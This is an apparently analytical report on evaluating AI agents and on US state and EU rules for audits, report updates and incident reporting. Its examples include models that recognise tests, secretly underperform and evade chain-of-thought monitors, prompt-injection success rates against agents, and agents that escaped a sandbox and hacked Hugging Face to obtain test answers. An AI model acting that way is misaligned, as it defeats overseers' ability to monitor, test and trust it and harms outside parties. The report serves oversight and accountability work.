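| Dots, malicious e-mails counted by run | 100 runs | 3.0% |
| Dots, malicious e-mails counted singly | 16,600 e-mails | 0.02% |

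The last two rows describe the same test. The smaller bound is valid only if every e-mail was an independent trial, but the 166 attacks in one run went to the same agent, and one attacker model wrote them all. If the agent starts treating e-mails as suspect after the first few attacks, the rest add little evidence. The bound that the test supports lies somewhere between the two, and a cautious report would give 3.0%. The rows also measure slightly different things, since the first concerns the chance of a failure in a whole run rather than in response to a single e-mail.

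More runs don't help with conditions that nobody tested. In AISI's simulation, Astra's failure rate was 0.4% with one set of instructions and 12% with another. If AISI had used only the stricter wording and 300 runs, it would have had about a 30% chance of seeing no failures. With no failures, the 1% bound would have been correct for that wording, but the failure rate with the other wording was 12 times that bound.

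An upper bound on the average failure rate across scenarios doesn't limit how often an attacker succeeds, because attackers can search for the conditions where the agent is weakest. A developer could fairly report, "We saw no failures in 300 independent runs with the shipped instructions and the monitor on (95% upper bound 1%)." Shortening this to "The agent does not take unauthorized actions" would overstate the result.

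### When the model recognizes the test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse because nothing seems to be at stake. Either way, the result is weaker evidence of how the model ordinarily behaves.

Testers usually detect this by searching the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning) for remarks about being tested. The rates vary greatly with the test:

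| Setting | Model | Runs with such remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo's tests, maximum effort | GPT-6 Astra | 50.6% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-6 Astra | 41.1% |
| Apollo's tests, extra-high effort | GPT-5.5 | 27.7% |
| OpenAI's simulated staff tasks | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% |
| OpenAI's simulated staff tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.8% |
| The original staff tasks | Several models | 0.76% |

Apollo concluded that, with such high rates and only three days of testing, Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment in either direction. OpenAI also found that, in the staff tasks where neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the 53% reduction across all tasks. This suggests that awareness of the test doesn't explain most of the improvement.

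The comparison is inconclusive because a model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Researchers can look inside the model for signs of this awareness and suppress them. All Things How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Anthropic did this with Opus 4.7, and that the model then behaved deceptively more often. The ordinary test had therefore overstated how honest the model was without that awareness.

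AISI says it does not yet know how far Astra's correct belief that the targets were fake influenced its simulated attacks. The attacks might be less alarming if Astra made them only because of that belief, but the belief is poor protection because a model may also hold it in real use. In earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated and then went beyond their task.

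None of the state laws asks for these rates. Good practice is to publish, for each test:

- the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test, and the model or person that looked for such remarks;
- the failure rate in the runs with and without them;
- how often the same remarks occur in ordinary use;
- the result after suppressing signs of awareness, if the developer can do this.

When no failures are observed, the upper bound on the failure rate should also be calculated without the runs in which the model mentions a test. If the model does so in half of 300 runs without failures, only 150 runs remain, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 2%. Even the 2% bound assumes that, in the other 150 runs, the model never recognized the test without mentioning it.

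### Astra's reduced monitorability

Much of this evidence depends on reading the model's reasoning, and OpenAI states that Astra's reasoning is a less reliable guide than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra writes less reasoning and leaves out more of the evidence a monitor needs. It is also better able to control what it writes, following instructions about form or content in 60.9% of chains of thought of roughly 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

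This ability also matters for capability tests. OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the models' reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform in secret.

OpenAI gives several reasons for releasing the model anyway. Most of the worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In sabotage tests, a specialized monitor that also had access to Astra's actions missed almost nothing. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, so any evasion may be limited to tasks that need little written reasoning.

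However, Astra can do more than Sol without writing out its reasoning. AISI tested how hard a maths problem each model could solve this way, measuring difficulty by how long people take. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 for Sol, though AISI notes that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training. In another test, just learning that a monitor would read its reasoning led Astra to write less of it.

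Reduced monitorability also casts some doubt on the lower rate of misconduct in OpenAI's simulated staff tasks, because OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the chain of thought. If Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating evidence, flags could have dropped from 73 to 34 partly because the monitor missed some misconduct. A check based only on actions and their results would help show how much misconduct actually fell.

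Forkast reports that researchers Tomek Korbak and Marcus Williams have publicly expressed deep concern about the decline. Buck Shlegeris, head of the safety organization Redwood Research, warns that monitoring written reasoning could fail completely if developers build models that reason more in internal loops without text. OpenAI says the results show the need for ways to audit a model beyond its chain of thought. It has promised not to accept a further decline beyond some limit without new evidence of alignment, but has not said what the limit is.

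### Are layered safeguards enough?

Developers argue that customers should judge the whole system, because no single layer has to be perfect. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI tested its production safeguards retrospectively and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. For Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals, filters, access limits and a monitor that can pause a conversation. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny as saying that injection attacks on Opus 5 succeed about 0% of the time when Anthropic combines the model's resistance with injection detectors and Claude Code's Auto Mode.

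Critics answer that a determined attacker can get through several layers of defense by trying repeatedly. According to Anthropic's figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, the first injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Newer models do much better, but the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned, according to SuperAlign, that injection may never be fully solved inside the model. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025.

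Safeguards also work only when they are switched on. AISI had switched off the cyber classifiers in its July tests, so the classifiers could not have stopped the 19 unsanctioned actions. Developers do the same to measure a model's full ability, so dangerous models often run with the least protection during testing.

The developers' argument is sound for everyday use of their own products. But it doesn't justify leaving out the results for the model alone, which show whether a new model is safer or merely has better filters. Both sets of tests need to use the same tasks and give the attacker the same budget, or readers can't work out what the safeguards contribute.

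A developer should also say where each safeguard doesn't apply, as OpenAI does for its monitor of misaligned behaviour. The monitor runs alongside the agent, so harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. It does not cover Astra in the older Chat Completions interface, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. For some requests through the newer Responses interface, the monitor can send an alert but can't connect the steps into one trajectory or pause the agent.

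## What outside evaluators, auditors and regulators ask to see

Most readers of a system card have to trust its results, but three kinds of outsider can check them. An evaluator tests the model, an auditor examines whether the developer did what it said, and a regulator can demand records and seek penalties.

Suppose a developer reports that its coding agent took no unauthorized actions in 300 runs with the monitor on. An evaluator would run the agent on new tasks, with the monitor on and off. An auditor would ask for the 300 trajectories and try to find out whether the testers had made 340 runs and discarded 40. A regulator could ask for the same records and for the messages in which managers decided to release the agent.

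### The evidence behind each check

| | Evaluator | Auditor | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What can the agent do, and when does it exceed its bounds? | Did the developer follow its framework and report its tests correctly? | Did the developer obey the law? |
| Access to the model | The release version and one with fewer safeguards | Enough to repeat a disputed test | Whatever the law allows it to demand |
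| Records of the agent | Scaffold, tools, standing instructions, written reasoning | All trajectories, including discarded runs, and the scoring code | Unredacted reports, and the trajectories and monitoring logs behind a disputed claim |
| Other records | Known flaws and earlier results | Framework, approvals, and reasons for excluding runs | Internal decisions and incident records |

This list is based on what evaluators and auditors need to do their work, and no frontier law contains it. An evaluator needs a version with fewer safeguards because an agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it. An auditor needs details of the test environment because a claim such as "the agent could not take over a corporate network" means little if the test network lacked half the software of a real one. Logs from ordinary use show whether the monitor was running.

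An auditor seldom has time to read every trajectory. Suppose that 6 of the 300 contain an unauthorized action that the scoring program missed. If the auditor reads 30 at random, the chance of missing all six is:

(270/300) × (269/299) × … × (265/295) ≈ 0.53

Reading 100 reduces that chance to about 9%. The auditor can do better by also searching all 300 for warning signs, such as blocked commands or newly created credentials, but only if the developer has kept searchable records of the tool calls. There can be a lot to search. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face in August 2026, it found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

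### The rules on outside evaluators

SB 53 requires a large developer to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require the developer to use any. A statement that no third party tested the model would satisfy that item. The developer must also describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk. Because it has to follow that framework, a firm promise of outside testing becomes enforceable. New York and Illinois require the same disclosure.

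Under Appendix 3.5 of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories generally need independent external evaluators to test the model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They are exempt if the model qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable.

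Under Appendix 3.4, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, whether the team is internal or external. Teams also need adequate computing power, engineering support, information about the model and access to it, which may include access to its internal workings. After release, signatories give some outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards.

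METR needs at least one to two weeks to run its software tests, so twenty business days (four working weeks) would leave time to read trajectories, repair faulty tasks and run them again. The AI Act itself doesn't set a period for providers that haven't signed the Code.

### What evaluators have received in practice

Recent evaluations of agents often took much less time than the 20 days in the Code. Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra, and the UK AI Security Institute spent about ten hours attacking the safeguards of GPT-5.3-Codex. Neither figure proves a breach of the Code, because the 20 days are a guide and other teams also tested these models.

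Outside evaluators' access has varied just as much. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex without its sandbox or approval requests, while SecureBio had to use the public website to test ChatGPT agent.

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements that give outside evaluators deeper access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the evaluators as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers responsible.

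Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. For this work, it will receive some unreleased models and records of flagged behaviour and OpenAI's responses. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

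Apollo's work comes closest to what an agent's safety report needs. Flagged actions show what the monitor caught and, when combined with the records of intervention, whether anybody stopped the agent in time.

A developer can put an outside evaluation in context by publishing its dates, the model version, the safeguards that were off and any subject that the developer excluded. The developer should also state whether it could edit or delay the findings. The state laws do not specify these details, but without them a reader can't tell how much work the evaluation involved.

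### Audits in Illinois

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an audit. From 1 January 2028, large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year, and the Attorney General receives the reports. The framework duty in Illinois starts on the same day, so the first auditors will have no earlier year of compliance with Illinois law to examine. They may still learn a lot from the frameworks that the same companies have had to follow in California since January 2026.

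A good audit result shows that a company kept its promises, not that its agent is safe. A company whose framework promises only a chat test can pass the audit by running that test carefully. An auditor's report is therefore most useful alongside an evaluator's, and a developer shouldn't cite the audit as evidence of how the agent behaves.

### Auditors in California

California has chosen to regulate AI auditors before requiring any audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a compulsory register for AI auditors, and SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-designated auditors, called independent verification organizations.

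Under AB 1405, a "covered" audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems needed for an AI system or model to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer followed its SB 53 framework would probably count. According to Mondaq, an auditor may not review its own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility for the subject at the audited company. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years.

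The audit report has to cover:

- the scope and objectives of the audit;
- the results, with supporting documentation;
- remedies for any deficiencies;
- whether the company followed its internal safety standards;
- the limitations of the audit.

The auditor must also sign and date a statement of compliance. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) adds that auditors may not retaliate against their own employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing. The limitations are especially important in an audit of an agent because they are the natural place to disclose that the auditor saw only final answers, or that the developer had deleted the failed runs.

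GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains the full text of the second law, which requires an auditor to show expertise in assessing the risks of an AI system or model and in choosing the metrics and methods before it can become a verification organization. The state must consider whether the organization has enough technical staff and remains free of the assessed company's control. The company may pay for the assessment at market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

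SB 813 covers systems as well as models, so it could apply to companies that frontier laws don't cover. For example, the small company behind the appointment agent could hire such an organization to assess its whole product, including the scaffold and the payment limits.

SB 813 expressly does not require anyone to undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". Verification organizations must report annually to the state on their methods, governance and funding, but these reports need not include findings about any particular developer.

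The law gives developers one possible reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that meets the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat it as a mitigating factor, but calls the exact meaning unclear. An audit could also hurt a developer that ignored the auditor's findings.

Newsom's executive order of 18 September 2026 moved the state's deadline for publishing the criteria for verification organizations from 1 January 2028, the date set by SB 813, to 1 May 2027. It also moved up the deadline for the auditor register, which AB 1405 had set at 1 January 2029, but Mondaq gives two new dates for it, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The later date fits better with Mondaq's statement that some deadlines moved by about a year. The ban on audits by unregistered auditors still starts on 1 January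 2029.

### What California's experts have proposed

The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reports that the ideas under consideration included placing verification organizations inside frontier companies to check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that state law requires. The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with advice from four outside experts. Newsom released it on 18 November 2026.

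UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* states that the recommendations are not binding and need the legislature's approval. Lawmakers could introduce bills from 7 December.

The proposals would make verification compulsory, reversing SB 813's central choice to keep it voluntary. According to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set baseline standards, and companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. Licensed verification organizations would turn the standards into tests, have sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

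The last item in the proposal would have evaluators report their findings directly to the state. Today, if an evaluator finds that an agent disables its monitor in 3% of runs, the state may never see that figure.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists other recommendations. Companies would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees would be protected. Developers would also have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency. For an agent, a convincing demonstration would have to include shutting down copies that are in the middle of a task and any that the agent has started on other machines.

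The state could itself order a shutdown if it had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court. California does not have this power today.

### What regulators can already demand

The EU's AI Office has much broader powers than any American state regulator of frontier models. The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it does so through the Office. Article 91 allows the Commission to request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to assess compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate the model. The Office can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other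 technical means.

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to a request. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, while SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation.

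The Office's first formal requests for information, sent in August, included questions on the Article 55 duties. Mätzler infers from those questions that the Office expects providers to sign the Code or follow it by another route, but the Office has not made signing compulsory. The Code also lets the Office request a larger random sample of trajectories, which a provider that has deleted its trajectories could not supply.

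California's Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of internal-use assessments, but SB 53 sets out no procedure for it to inspect the tests behind them. The attorney general can investigate under general powers, and a lawsuit such as the one against OpenAI can force a company to hand over internal documents, but both normally happen only after something has gone wrong.

### NIST's guidance on agents

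The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a US federal agency that develops technical standards. It does not enforce frontier AI laws, but SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they approach national standards. NIST's publications can therefore affect what an auditor asks.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has published several works on testing agents. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025), published when the center was called the US AI Safety Institute, describes prompt injection attacks on an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and a new one designed for that model succeeded 81% of the time. Repeating attacks 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. Although the model is old, the results still suggest to an auditor that a developer that tried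 only published attacks, once each, has probably underestimated the risk.

*Cheating on AI Agent Evaluations* (2025) describes agents that cheated on hacking challenges by looking up solutions online, and recommends reviewing transcripts for such behaviour. Like the work on hijacking, it is non-binding technical advice.

In January 2026, the center published *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2) as an initial public draft. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. Anyone who relies on it in a report should call it a draft and name the version, because NIST may change the text. That month the center also asked the public for information about securing agents. That notice consists of questions, so a developer can't claim to comply with it.

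### Stated and inferred expectations

Companies and their advisers easily mistake guesses about a regulator's expectations for rules, so the table separates what official texts state from what developers can only infer.

| Expectation | Stated or inferred | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Stated in the three state acts | Binding on large frontier developers |
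| Use independent external evaluators for systemic risks | Stated in Appendix 3.5 of the EU Code | Voluntary, with exceptions |
| Allow 20 business days for most evaluations | Stated in Appendix 3.4 of the EU Code | Voluntary guide |
| Answer the AI Office's formal requests and give it access to the model | Stated in the AI Act | Binding |
| Undergo a yearly audit | Stated in the Illinois act | Binding on large frontier developers from 2028 |
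| Sign the EU Code or comply with its chapters another way | Inferred by Mätzler | None by itself |
| Keep every trajectory behind a published result | Inferred from how auditors and the AI Office would check it | Good practice |
| Follow NIST's draft on benchmarks | Inferred from SB 53's reference to national standards | None; the text is a draft |
| Commission a voluntary audit to reduce liability in California | Inferred by Mondaq from SB 813 | Uncertain until a court decides |

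### Compulsory or voluntary verification

The main American alternative to compulsory verification is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed on 29 September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

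The accord has already had some effect. OpenAI linked its agreements with the four evaluators to its commitments under the accord, and announced them less than two months after signing. A statute would have taken longer. The access OpenAI describes is also deeper than anything SB 53 requires, and a company may be more willing to open its training runs to an evaluator it trusts than to one a state has assigned. Voluntary terms can also change as quickly as the tests do.

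Supporters of compulsory verification start from the developers' conflict of interest. "The companies building this technology do not get to grade their own safety," said Xavier Becerra, California's governor-elect, in *What they are saying* (2026), a page of supportive comments chosen by the California governor's office. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer chooses the evaluator and what is evaluated, and can decline to renew. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs keep working with them.

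SB 813's ban on payments that depend on the result would not remove this pressure, because an auditor paid the same fee whatever the result can still lose next year's contract. The November report therefore suggests considering a system in which state officials assign the evaluations. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who praises the report, notes that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays and who selects. Those are among the most important questions for independence.

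Another weakness of voluntary assessments is that they can be heavily redacted, as METR's assessment of Anthropic was. The company may have had sound commercial or security reasons for the redactions. A regulator entitled to the unredacted findings could at least judge those reasons, and the company could still withhold the details from the public.

Compulsory verification also needs enough people to do it. As an invented example, suppose ten developers each release a model every two months, and testing one risk takes a team 20 business days per release. The 60 evaluations a year would take 1,200 team days, or about five full-time teams working 250 days each. Testing the four risks that the EU Code names would take about 19 teams. The same few organizations already appear repeatedly in system cards, so a shortage is quite likely. Ziosi and colleagues, who favour pairing disclosure with verification,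 also write that California will need to strengthen its evaluation ecosystem.

If a law required audits before enough qualified auditors existed, companies could end up buying superficial audits. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) lists avoiding "regulatory theater" among the report's concerns. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts that in 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits for the largest developers, several of whom fiercely opposed it. The incidents of 2026 changed his position. Anthropic's Tino Cuéllar has since said the company is encouraged that the new report moves the discussion of independent evaluation forward, though his statement stops short of endorsing every proposal.

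The case for a compulsory minimum is stronger, because the accord cannot bind a company that refuses to sign or loses interest. But the minimum should cover access, time and independence, and leave the choice of tests to evaluators, who can change them as agents improve. Voluntary agreements could still go further, for instance by letting evaluators follow a training run from the inside. Until a law settles who selects the evaluators, a developer can make its choice of evaluator easier to trust by publishing the contract terms, including who may end the contract and who approves the final text.

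## When the report must be updated and incidents reported

Even an independent evaluation covers an agent only as it was when tested. Developers keep changing their agents after release, often without further training the model, and agents sometimes do things that testers did not predict. The laws therefore require developers to update their reports and notify authorities of the worst incidents.

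### How an agent becomes riskier with the same weights

Suppose a developer sells an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. The agent takes 50 steps per task and makes a wrong payment in 0.01% of steps. A person reviews the payments and stops 90% of the wrong ones, and no payment can exceed $500. The average loss per task is then at most:

50 × 0.0001 × 0.1 × $500 = $0.25

The developer can greatly increase this figure without changing the weights:

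| Change to the product | Maximum average loss per task |
|---|---|
| None | $0.25 |
| Runs grow from 50 steps to 500 | $2.50 |
| Nobody reviews the payments | $2.50 |
| The payment limit rises from $500 to $50,000 | $25 |
| All three | $2,500 |

Together, these changes multiply the possible loss by 10,000, though each might look modest in a product announcement. The example assumes that the error rate per step stays the same in longer runs. That may be too optimistic, because OpenAI's dots committed violations more often in longer series of tasks.

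The effect of a new tool is harder to calculate because the tool can create a risk that the earlier tests didn't cover. For example, if the payment agent gets a web browser, strangers can place hostile instructions on pages it reads. A report written before that change may not include any prompt injection tests.

### What "substantially modified" means in California

SB 53 and the New York act both leave it to large developers to explain in their frameworks when a model is "substantially modified" enough to need a new transparency report.

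SB 53 gives some support to two readings of that phrase. Its definition of a frontier model counts the computing power used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications", which suggests that developers modify a model by training it. On that reading, adding a tool never requires a new report. However, the copy of the act in AGORA defines an AI model as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A developer that removes an approval step has arguably changed that system. The first, narrower reading is more natural, but no court has decided between them.

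A developer that publishes no new report still has to consider whether its old one is accurate. If the report states that a person approves every payment, and the developer later drops the approvals but leaves the report online, the attorney general could argue that the statement has become misleading. SB 53 doesn't specify whether leaving an outdated statement online counts as making it, so it is safer to date statements and mark those that are no longer true.

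### What the EU Code counts as a reason to update

Under Measure 7.6 of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, signatories update the Model Report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their case for accepting the model's risks. Samwald and colleagues list several examples. The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances may change materially, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power at run time. People may use the model or build it into AI systems in materially different ways. Better testing methods may also become available.

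A new tool does not automatically require an update. A calculator would hardly weaken the case for releasing a model, but a payment card might. If the developer makes a deliberate change that requires an update, it must complete a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. If the update is needed for another reason, such as customers connecting the model to industrial controls, the developer has a "reasonable amount of time" to do this. It then gives the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, although the Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days, as it can for a first report.

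Incidents and near misses are also grounds for an update, even if they involve another company's model with similar abilities and affordances. A near miss is a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so other signatories with comparable models had reason to check whether their own reports were still valid.

Each signatory must also update the report at least every six months for the most capable of its own models on the market. It can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer. The first exception will seldom apply to an agent that gains new tools every few weeks. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that explains what changed and why.

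The table compares the two regimes. The Code lists each of these changes as a possible ground for updating the report, if the change materially undermines the case for release.

| Change after release | New report in California? | When a necessary EU update is due |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Depends on the developer's framework | Before the change is released |
| A new tool, with the same weights | Unclear | Before the change is released |
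| Longer runs or fewer approvals | Unclear | Before the change is released |
| Customers build a new kind of agent | Probably not | Within a reasonable time |
| A serious incident with a similar model elsewhere | No | Within a reasonable time |

### How developers write their own triggers

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 gives three examples of grounds for updating a Model Report: further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, a use or integration into "OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. These are narrower than the Code's examples because they omit additional tools and integration into systems that customers build. OpenAI could still update its report for a new tool, since the list contains only examples. OpenAI also considers a six-month update unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the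 natural reading of the Code is that propensities and affordances must be unchanged too.

The May version limits these triggers to models covered by the EU AI Act. It does not explain how OpenAI decides that a model is substantially modified, although SB 53 requires that explanation. OpenAI might point to its older Preparedness Framework, but it has not designated that document as its SB 53 framework. The closest provision in the new framework covers "lighter-touch" tests, which OpenAI may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risk has materially changed.

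METR's example framework, a template rather than any developer's own policy, is much more specific. It calls for quick tests before a model receives new tools, before new teams get access, and before the model runs significant internal operations. It also calls for a full reassessment if the assumptions behind the decision to accept the risk change materially.

Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and similar laws. Its announcement of the framework repeated the company's proposal for a federal law under which developers would update system cards "if models are substantially modified", but did not define that phrase either. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) acknowledges that it is difficult to anticipate everything the public might do with a model. No report written before release can cover every change in use, which is a good reason to include such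 changes among the triggers for an update.

A developer can also change the trigger. Google DeepMind expects its *Frontier Safety Framework* to "evolve substantially", and Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of twelve developers' frameworks, argues that nobody can hold a developer to a standard that it can revise unnoticed. The study also says that the Californian and European rules require only a snapshot of the revised document, which is slightly unfair because SB 53 requires a published justification for material changes and the Code requires a changelog for every update. But the developer decides which changes are material under SB 53, and the Code's changelog may reach only the AI Office.

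It is good practice to define the trigger so that an outsider can tell when it has occurred. A framework could require an updated report before the developer:

- adds a tool that lets the agent act in a kind of system it could not reach before;
- removes an approval step, or lets customers remove it;
- raises a limit on spending, run length or parallel copies above the highest value it has tested.

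A company may change an agent every week and cannot write a full report each time. The third condition partly solves this problem, because a developer that has already tested payments of up to $50,000 can later raise the customer limit from $500 to $5,000 without running that test again. For other changes, a dated addendum with the new tests would often be enough as a public document, although the Code still requires a full assessment when the case for release is in doubt.

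### Which incidents developers must report

California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
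4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to undermine the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The definition covers models that a developer uses only internally. In fact, California's reporting form has to ask whether the incident involved internal use.

The EU Code sorts serious incidents by the harm to which the model led, directly or indirectly. A developer must report:

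- within 2 days, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- within 5 days, a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights;
- within 10 days, a person's death;
- within 15 days, serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights.

Incident reporting itself is compulsory under Article 55 of the AI Act, but these deadlines come from the voluntary Code.

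| | California | New York, from 1 January 2027 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A finding that it occurred, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Awareness, or reasonable suspicion, that the model was involved |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | Same | No separate deadline |
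| Normal recipient | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | An office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Same | Updates at least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

Suppose a monitor flags on 1 March that an agent may have deceived the company and switched off its logging. By 3 March, engineers have enough evidence to reasonably believe it did, and on 20 March they confirm it. If the event meets the definition of a critical safety incident, New York's deadline is 6 March. In California, the developer might argue that it discovered the incident only on 20 March, which would make the deadline 4 April. Davis Wright Tremaine advises companies to make sure staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to meet New York's deadline.

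The European definition of an incident is also much wider. If an agent in a hospital deletes the wrong medication record and a patient dies, the Code requires a report within ten days. The state laws require a report only if the death resulted from a loss of control, and an agent that makes a mistake while following instructions may not be out of control.

California's form covers little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies. Developers can file these reports confidentially, according to Cal OES's web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. From 2027, Cal OES will publish an anonymized summary each year. Under the Code, the first report covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response. Later reports add an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs, outputs and any safeguard that failed.

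For an agent, that analysis depends on the trajectories, the scaffold's settings and the monitoring logs. Samwald and colleagues warn that such information may be lost or overwritten before a developer learns of an incident, so the developer has to start keeping it before any incident occurs. The Code requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years.

A developer may also be unaware of an incident involving an agent that a customer built. Signatories of the Code must therefore tell customers and users how to report incidents to them. In California, members of the public can report incidents directly to Cal OES.

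### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped from OpenAI's sandbox during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack took place from 11 to 13 July.

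Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found on 20 July that they were probably its own and said so publicly the next day. KQED reports that the attack involved more than 17,000 automated actions and that it was at first unclear whether the attackers had taken customer data. Reuters reported on 28 July that the agents had also compromised a customer of a second company, Modal Labs, according to the AI Incident Database, which collects press reports about harm from AI.

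In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the event against the definition shared by the state laws. The first three kinds of incident require injury, death or enormous damage, and none had occurred. For the fourth, it was uncertain whether the event met any of the requirements. The agents had evaded OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not known whether they had tried to hide this. The test was designed to measure hacking skill, and did not include attacking a real company. Arnold and Llerena considered a "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to show because the damage was limited.

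That last point is debatable, because SB 53's list of catastrophic incidents includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control. An agent that escapes a sandbox and attacks an outside company has done both on a small scale. The lack of clear evidence of deception seems a stronger reason why the event might fall outside the definition.

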